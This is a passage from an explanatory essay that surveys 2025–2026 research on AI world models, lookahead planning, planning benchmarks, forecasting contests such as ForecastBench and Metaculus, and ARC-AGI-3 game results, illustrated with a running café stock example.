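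Planning again after each observation keeps errors from building up. Suppose the café sells bread from a freezer, and its system's predictions of daily sales are typically off by 14 loaves. If someone counts the loaves every evening, the system's estimate of the next evening's stock will also be off by about 14. If nobody counts them for 20 days, the estimate will typically be off by 14 × √20, or about 63 loaves, if the daily errors are independent and are as often too high as too low.

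But if the system relies on books about typical cafés and overestimates demand by 10 loaves a day, that error alone will put its stock estimate off by 200 loaves after 20 days. Counting the loaves in the freezer corrects the estimate, but the system will overestimate the next day's sales by 10 again unless it also changes its world model. Planning again therefore makes up for not knowing the current situation, but not for a mistaken belief about how the café works.

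It also can't undo an irreversible step, such as signing a ten-year lease on the wrong shop.

Searching through more plans creates another problem, because the plan that looks best is often one the world model has overrated. Suppose ten plans would all earn the same profit, but the estimate for each is typically off by 20, with errors that follow a bell curve. The highest estimate will be too high by about 31 on average, or by about 50 with 100 plans. A longer search with the same flawed world model can therefore raise the profit the system expects without improving its decision.

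### Training a language model to predict an environment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well language models predict the results of actions in five text environments. Each model received the history so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to predict the text the environment would return. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly.

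The researchers tested seven general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first without examples and then with three. They also trained two small models on records of other agents' actions in each environment. The small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had previously learned only to predict text. The last column gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Environment | General models, no examples | General models, three examples | Small model after training |
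|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 35–65% | 57–77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 13–57% | 49–73% | 99% |
| Text adventure games | 0–18% | 11–49% | 71% |
| Online shopping | 46–59% | 57–66% | 79% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The training records for each of the top three environments came from 40,000 episodes in which GPT-4o acted. Those for shopping came from 70,000 episodes, and those for software tools from 160,000 single exchanges.

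The general models' low scores are partly due to strict marking. GPT-5 had the lowest prediction score on household tasks without examples, at 35%, but when it acted in the household itself it completed 91% of the tasks, more than any other model. Three examples raised its prediction score to 67%. They can't have taught it much about kitchens, but they did show it the wording of the environment's replies. Li and colleagues point out that different sentences can describe the same situation in the adventure games. The trained model's 49% on software tools also looks less poor beside the 79% its answers scored on a measure of shared words.

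The 99.9% on household tasks is also flattering because the model received a full description of the household at the start, including details that the acting agent couldn't see, such as what was in a closed drawer. In the shopping test it had no such description of the products for sale, so it had to invent search results. When the simulation began with real search results instead, plans that GPT-4o worked out inside it succeeded nearly as often as its ordinary attempts, compared with only 56% as often before. Like the café manager who had only read about typical cafés, the simulator had been missing facts about one particular shop.

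This comparison also tests long plans better than checking for exact wording does. On average across seven agents, actions planned in the trained simulator and then repeated in the actual environment succeeded 96% as often as direct attempts on household tasks, and 67% as often in the shop. If every mismatch in wording had ruined a plan, 79% accuracy at each step would have left only 9% of ten-step plans intact.

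Variety in the training records mattered, as it did for the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes. A simulator of science experiments trained only on GPT-4o's actions worked badly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The plans GPT-4o-mini made with the simulator succeeded 49% as often in the actual environment as that model's direct attempts. Training the simulator on the same number of records from four different agents raised the figure to 81%.

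These results support the view that text can convey experience second-hand. The small models never chose an action, yet they learned to predict a simulated household almost perfectly from written records. But someone had to make those records, and in the three more regular environments, accuracy didn't stop improving much until about 20,000 episodes. That many are easy to collect in software but impossible to collect in a single café. All the models had also already been trained on a great deal of text, so the experiment doesn't show how many more episodes a model without that training would have needed.

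Li and colleagues also used a simulator to prevent irreversible mistakes. In the shopping test, checking out ends the task, so they had the agent simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. Allowing up to 50 checks often helped less than allowing a few. The researchers think repeated checking changed how the agents behaved. Repeated checking also gives a flawed simulator more chances to wrongly predict success for a bad purchase.

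In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team tried the same idea on a much larger scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million records of agents using software, including terminals, web search and phone apps. The models received screens as written descriptions, not pictures. They were also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions. Another language model compared each prediction with the environment's real reply and scored it on qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, so harmless differences in wording lowered the score only slightly.

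The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it was built from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The special training helped, but the lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. Web search was the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.8, because the answer depends on what is on the web at the time. A smaller model given reinforcement learning on terminals alone also got better at predicting web search, software repair and other tools, so it had evidently learned something general about how software responds to actions.

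Practice in a simulator can train agents better than real experience. Agents that practiced searching an invented world, where Qwen-AgentWorld could deliberately make the search results difficult, scored 50.3% on a test of real searches, compared with 45.6% for agents that practiced with a live search engine. The invented facts kept the agents from answering from memory, so they had to learn to search. But simulated practice helped less when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state. A café owner would have to give the simulator the same kind of detail about stock, prices and customers.

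A language model can also write its world model as a program, which people can inspect and which applies the same rules every time, including any mistaken ones. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of Atari games from records of play and a short file describing each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult maze game, the simulator predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, but it was still wrong about half the time.

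### What agents do with an accurate simulator

In the experiments on shopping and search, poor predictions limited the value of lookahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed that problem by giving agents an exact copy of their environment. Before each move, an agent could try an action in the copy and see the result. The researchers tested nine models trained on both text and images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to their targets.

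With access to the copy, six of the nine models completed fewer tasks on average, one did equally well, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the copy at least once in 7% of tasks and GPT-5 in 21%. Llama-4-Maverick did so in 99.6%, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Making the agents simulate before every action lowered average performance further.

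Because the copy was exact, the quality of the predictions had little to do with the failures. Some agents kept simulating and planning without making progress, and others misread the results or used them only to confirm a bad idea. Among the exceptions, GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, so a strong model could sometimes use the copy well. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several different possibilities and compare them, as a tree search does automatically.

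Evidence from later models is indirect and mixed. *Agentic World Modeling* (April 2026), a survey, still treats when to simulate and how to use the results as open problems. It also describes MCP-Cosmos, in which agents simulate their use of software tools and revise the plan before running it. This improved results on more than twenty tasks. In *Embo-Harness* (November 2026), GPT-6-generation models controlled robots. Adding a step in which a model first divided the task into parts made the robots slower and no more successful. But that step didn't involve a simulator, so the result doesn't show whether these models would use one better than the models Qian and colleagues tested.

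Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, provide a more direct comparison of lookahead and experience. They built a system that decides at each point how many steps to look ahead, because looking too far makes errors worse, and compared it with other methods using the same small text model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
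| No lookahead, no extra training | 17% | 15% |
| RAP | 28% | 11% |
| Adjustable lookahead, agent not trained | 36% | 20% |
| Imitating expert demonstrations, no lookahead | 68% | 52% |
| Imitation plus training to predict results | 83% | 56% |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning and adjustable lookahead | 85% | 60% |

Lookahead usually helped, but records of how experts did these tasks helped far more. RAP did worse in the shop than an agent with no lookahead. The results in the bottom two rows are close, which suggests that once a model has learned what actions do in an environment, explicitly predicting their results adds little on these tasks.

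But this was a small model from 2024. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 completed 91% of household tasks without training on that environment. Greater general ability can therefore replace much local experience, at least in a simulated home where drawers and microwaves work as expected. GPT-5's general ability also came from images and reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that text alone could supply it.

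### Planning when the rules are known

Planning puzzles test lookahead on its own, because the system receives all the rules and the complete starting position. In Blocksworld, for example, the system has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program can check each move, so no person has to judge whether the plan works.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati became the best-known critic of language models' planning. Tests with PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, showed that the models' plans often looked plausible but didn't work. The models did far worse when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, even though this doesn't change the solution. As *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models shouldn't plan alone. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which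 a model suggests plans and separate programs check them.

That conclusion was fair for the models of the time, but newer models have overtaken it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds and compared language models with classical planners, which are programs built to search for plans. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench had at most five blocks, while theirs had up to 477. The models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem. An updated version of the results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026:

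| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 learned from text and reinforcement learning, without images, so the ability doesn't depend on having seen blocks. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to its training for reasoning. The table is therefore good evidence that text can produce this ability when combined with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but not that text alone can.

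Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified familiar puzzles in disguise, such as a grid with objects to push that had the structure of the game Sokoban. Memory may have helped it with those puzzles. But it never identified four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those four it solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones.

The models also produced some very long plans, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. If errors at each step were independent, a 50% chance of completing a plan that long would require 99.96% accuracy per step. The models probably managed this partly because they work in writing and can find and correct mistakes before they answer. Many of the plans also repeat a simple pattern. The classical planners used far less computing power, often solving a problem in seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models needed large amounts of specialized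 hardware.

Many models still plan worse when names are disguised. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) found that changing the names sharply reduced the success of several reasoning models. On one kind of problem, asking OpenAI's o4-mini to translate the names back into sensible ones raised its success rate from 60% to 98%. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of its Blocksworld problems with disguised names, while a system that combined the text model Qwen3-32B with planning software solved 74% to 79%. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a language model trained on ten kinds of planning problem produced valid plans about 80% of the time, but its skill didn't carry over reliably to two new kinds.

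Even with full information, these puzzles differ from real decisions in the consequences of a mistake. A model can discard a bad plan, but an agent that acts too soon may be unable to undo what it did. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each. When the models wrote a complete plan before acting, the best result was 78% of solvable problems solved, compared with 40% when they acted one step at a time and any impossible action ended the attempt.

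An agent could have read the whole problem, made a complete plan and then carried it out, so acting didn't have to be harder. It could also check the current state at any time, but the agents did so before only 7% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Tree of Thoughts, an elaborate search method, used about 22 times as much text as a direct answer, with no clear benefit. The models recognized fewer than one in ten of the impossible problems. The researchers chose older models without special training for reasoning, so current models may do much better.

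### Looking ahead to what is worth finding out

Planning puzzles state the rules and starting position, which an inexperienced decision-maker often doesn't know. Lookahead can show whether these facts are worth finding out, but it can't supply them.

Suppose the café manager knows from reading that cafés vary, and considers the textbook pattern of demand and this café's actual, quieter pattern equally likely. Ordering 40 loaves would then earn an average of 100 a day and ordering 60 would earn 95, so 40 is the better choice. If the manager could learn which pattern was right before ordering, they would order 60 loaves in the textbook case and earn 120, or 40 in the quieter case and earn 90, for an expected average of 105. The information is therefore worth up to 5 a day until the manager would have learned it anyway, and asking a predecessor for an old notebook costs almost nothing.

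A system that has learned only from text can also do this calculation if it allows for the possibility that the café isn't typical. It then has to stop and ask. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested could check their situation by taking one extra step, but in more than half of the attempts in which they took any action, they never checked.

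## Forecasting real events

Unlike planning puzzles, many real decisions depend on events that follow no known rules, such as whether a government will fall or how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. Forecasting contests, where entrants predict such events, are the cleanest test of judgement learned from text. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a system can't have memorized them, as Collins and Thorne suspected systems had done with famous puzzles. Almost all the evidence is in writing, so a system without senses is at little disadvantage. Once the outcome is known, anyone can calculate the score.

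If a forecasting contest asks about events that have already happened, a system may have read the outcome in training or find it in a search. The two main contests, ForecastBench and the tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ask about future events.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and found that specialists barely did better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters. These unusually good human forecasters serve as a benchmark for AI.

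### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone makes three forecasts about the café's street:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council closes the road | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A heatwave arrives | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
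| A rival café opens | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The score is the average of the last column, about 0.137. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the average penalty is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the left-hand part, which is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. For an event with a 70% chance, the right-hand part is 0.21, even for a forecaster who knows the true chance. An exaggerated forecast of 90% would average a score of 0.25, no better than a noncommittal forecast of 50%.

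ForecastBench converts the Brier score B into an index, (1 − √B) × 100, on which higher is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The three forecasts above would score 63.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

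In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still outperformed the best model they tested, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101 (lower is better). In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a specialized system that equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

By July 2026 several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best-scoring system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for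 one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a slightly worse system could easily get the same results. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves information, discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date, and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

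Harford gives later scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialized AI. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general language models without special preparation score just over 61. All four scores are closer to the chimp's 50 than to 100. General language models now forecast almost as well as ordinary people, and the best specialized systems forecast clearly better than ordinary people do.

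### Bots against professionals

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because bots and people answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, then compared those bots' combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts.

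Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a head-to-head score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The intervals for the first five seasons below are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

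| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

For a year the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals, then they closed most of the gap. The further change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from luck. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

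The best individual human forecasters still have a small lead over the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, but in summer only four did. Combining more bots didn't always help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, as one would expect when many of the bots forecast poorly.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone and usually has about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works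 with Preseen, considers the Cup more of an exhibition than a strict comparison. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes first.

### Whether the parity is real

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares new systems with old human forecasts, which superforecasters made on one set of questions in July 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time and without teams, although research on superforecasting suggests that people forecast best in teams.

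ForecastBench tries to correct for forecasters answering different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how this works for market questions. On the 57 that have resolved from the 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market prices, read as probabilities, scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. ForecastBench subtracts that margin from the market's average score on all the questions so far, about 0.0769, to get 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions, which gives an index of 76.6.

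This treats an advantage over the market in 2024 as equal to the same advantage in 2026. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an easier mix of questions and found almost no effect. But the markets may have changed. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the superforecasters had less accurate prices to beat, and the correction makes them look better than they are. The superforecasters might also have improved since then, with AI's help.

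Only new human forecasts can settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford said those forecasts were still being gathered. Much of the objection doesn't apply to Metaculus's results, because its professionals are up to date and it combines their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals win "by a large margin". They did in most seasons up to mid-2025, but not in spring or summer 2026.

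Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to dismiss, because many of them reward looking up data. Even some market questions do, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the other types. This fits the complaint, though the samples were small.

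De Neufville used to think that language models would be held back by their lack of the tacit knowledge people get from living. He now thinks this matters less, because human forecasters often rely on judgement only when a full analysis would take too long, and a bot has time to do one. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is a good argument where the relevant data exist, but not where the past is a poor guide. In the summer of 2026, for example, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Human and AI forecasters made the same mistake, so comparing them with each other wouldn't have revealed it.

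The most technical objection is that a system can do well by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Dominus calculated that submitting the price itself would score 70.93 on market questions, and tested 527 entries against that score. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

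Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Considered alone, each beat the price by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out before the analysis. But among the 90 or so entries that might have been as good as the price, chance alone would have produced about two apparent winners, which is how many there were. Cassi's system has probably added something to the price, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

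A market price combines the views of many people with money at stake, so failing to beat it isn't a sign of poor judgement. The superforecasters saw the prices too. A better test of independent judgement is whether a system's forecasts add information that the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than prices from busy prediction markets, but averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, which couldn't have happened if it had only copied them.

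In a less encouraging test by the Financial Times, an AI system matched the market in forecasting US interest rate decisions, but its own explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were certain of a cut before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, when the market put the chance in the low 90s percent. They were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence, because an event with a 92% chance usually happens.

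### What the systems had besides training text

All the leading forecasters use more than what they learned from text in training. They search for news, reason at length and combine several models. Most of these models also learned from images and through reinforcement learning. The winning bot in Metaculus's spring tournament used several search services and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

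An experiment by ForecastBench shows the importance of current information. Its baseline models, which lack the specialized systems' tools, answer the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus found that they typically scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. The price supplies other people's judgement as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much news alone would have helped. The best models may also do better than the typical score.

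The ability to process images seems to matter much less. Metaculus ran 65 simple bots with the same instructions, and the best twelve all received news summaries from the same service. The top bot used GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.32 points against the others. A bot using DeepSeek-V3.2, a text model trained with reinforcement learning, came fifth with 7.22, ahead of bots using several models that can process images. These bots' confidence intervals overlap, so even the gap between first and fifth place could be luck.

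The same tournament gives a rough estimate of the benefit of longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.94 in the version set up for long reasoning and 6.20 in the other, while GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 and 6.47. These gains are uncertain and look modest beside DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement in contest mathematics, probably because a model can't work out a fact about Ethiopia that the news summary left out by reasoning for longer.

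Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of model progress. Winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1 for the others. Most winners also corrected their probabilities afterwards, a step called calibration. For example, if the events a bot called 90% likely had happened only 80% of the time, its maker could lower its future forecasts. Correcting forecasts from past results requires a small amount of the feedback that Sutton says language models lack. This feedback comes from the system's own forecasts, though the system never had to act on them.

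The results therefore support the claim that systems that read the news and reason about it can match expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The results don't support the same claim about models that rely only on the text they were trained on, because these seem to do poorly.

### How much of the future anyone can predict

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten quotes them as saying that such events have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to that limit. In the formula for the average Brier score, this would mean that skilled people have made (f − p)² small and that nearly all the remaining penalty is p(1 − p).

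The size of that remainder depends on what a forecaster can find out. Someone who knows only that half of such votes pass can give a particular vote a 50% chance, with an unavoidable penalty of 0.25. Someone who has counted the committed members may be able to say 95%, which lowers the unavoidable penalty to 0.0475. Better research can keep lowering it until only events that nobody could foresee are left. Astral Codex Ten compares this to weather forecasting, where six-month forecasts still aren't possible but six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990. Forecasting skill must have a limit, but it could be just beyond the best human forecasters or very far beyond them.

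Market prices, at least, haven't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, since combining them with *AIA Forecaster*'s predictions improved them. This doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because their prediction compares AI with trained people, especially those working in teams and with simple automated tools. Such a team might beat the market by as much as the combination did.

To refute them, AI would have to clearly outscore a team like that on new geopolitical questions that both answer at the same time. If bots instead draw level and stop improving while language models get better at other things, the prediction will look right. The results so far fit both possibilities, because bots that have just drawn level with people could be about to overtake them or could have reached a ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten, there should be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer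 within two.

A small lead would take much longer to confirm. With 99 questions in spring 2026, Metaculus could measure the gap only to within about 3.6 points either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,300 questions.

### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast is nearly enough to make a decision when the decision doesn't affect the event. The number of loaves the café orders doesn't change how many people want bread, so the manager needs only a forecast of demand and the costs of ordering too many or too few. Betting is similar. If a contract costs $0.40 and pays $1 when an event happens, and the event has a 55% chance of happening, buying the contract earns $0.15 on average. An AI founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting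 site Kalshi. That would be impressive evidence of good decisions as well as good forecasts, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

A forecast of what will happen is much less useful when the decision affects the event. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a café will sell 38 loaves tomorrow. The owner still can't tell whether to offer a discount, because that decision requires forecasts of sales both with and without it. De Neufville similarly notes that decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know what would make it more or less likely.

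Conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if some other event happens, come closer to decision-making. About a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Alexander, who reports this from conversations with people at the Institute, says the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

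A perfect conditional forecast can still mislead people about what a choice would cause, for the same reason that more people died with the helpful drug. In Alexander's example, someone asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes even if voting for them wouldn't harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might continue into 2027.

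One possible solution is to ask for many narrower forecasts that also specify conditions such as the state of the economy before the election. Covering every combination of ten such conditions would be far too much work for a team of people, but an AI could do it affordably. At least one company does something like this. According to Alexander, nobody has studied how well it works, and it can't correct for a cause that isn't among the specified conditions.

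Forecasting the effects of a decision is difficult to study in the real world because only one of the possible actions is ever taken. Nobody will see the 2027 economy that would have followed the other election result. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see how often each outcome follows.

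Suppose that cities with walls fall in 40% of games and cities without them in 20%, because players mostly build walls when an enemy is near. Researchers could take one saved game with an enemy approaching and replay it 200 times with walls and 200 times without. If the city fell in 40% of the replays with walls and 70% of those without, walls would have cut the risk by 30 percentage points in that situation. A system that mistook the correlation in the original games for the effect of walls would have advised against building them.

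Freeciv is easier to forecast than the real world. Alexander suggests that accuracy may still fall by a similar amount in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, so the game could give a preliminary measure of that loss. But every cause in Freeciv follows from rules that people have written down, and a language model has probably read them. A system could do well at causal forecasts in the game and still struggle where it has to discover the rules for itself.

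## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

Forecasting contests and planning puzzles let a system rely on what other people have written. People who think judgement needs interaction can fairly ask for a test in an environment whose rules nobody has published. The system then has to try things, work out from the results how the environment behaves and what counts as success, and act on its conclusions. Reading cannot have taught it what it will find, but may have taught it how to investigate, as it did for the language model that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

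### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. In one game, the player has to discover that turning a bucket and then dipping it in paint reproduces a target pattern.

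The designers tried to make earlier reading useless. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided similarities with existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. After the easy first level of each game, random play almost never succeeds. Models don't need vision to play, because they receive each grid as text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

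To find out how quickly people learn the games, the Foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play them. About ten people tried each game, once each. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Foundation first used the second-best player's number of actions, but a lucky early choice could then set the baseline.

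If the baseline for a level is h actions and a model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 would therefore score 1%. In practice it would score nothing, because the Foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as people scores only 25%.

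The 100% human score in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't describe a typical person. People finished 145 of their 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private games ARC Prize uses for official scores. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest of the leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why they failed. Most often, the models identified what an action did but couldn't turn this into a useful rule. In a game with a bucket, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

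Both models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Learning from text can therefore hurt performance when a new situation only looks familiar. Completing a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then kept clicking on the targets in the next level, which required it to match and push shapes. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it.

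Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. The standard-harness scores after September come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no score |
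| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With its reasoning preserved and at the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

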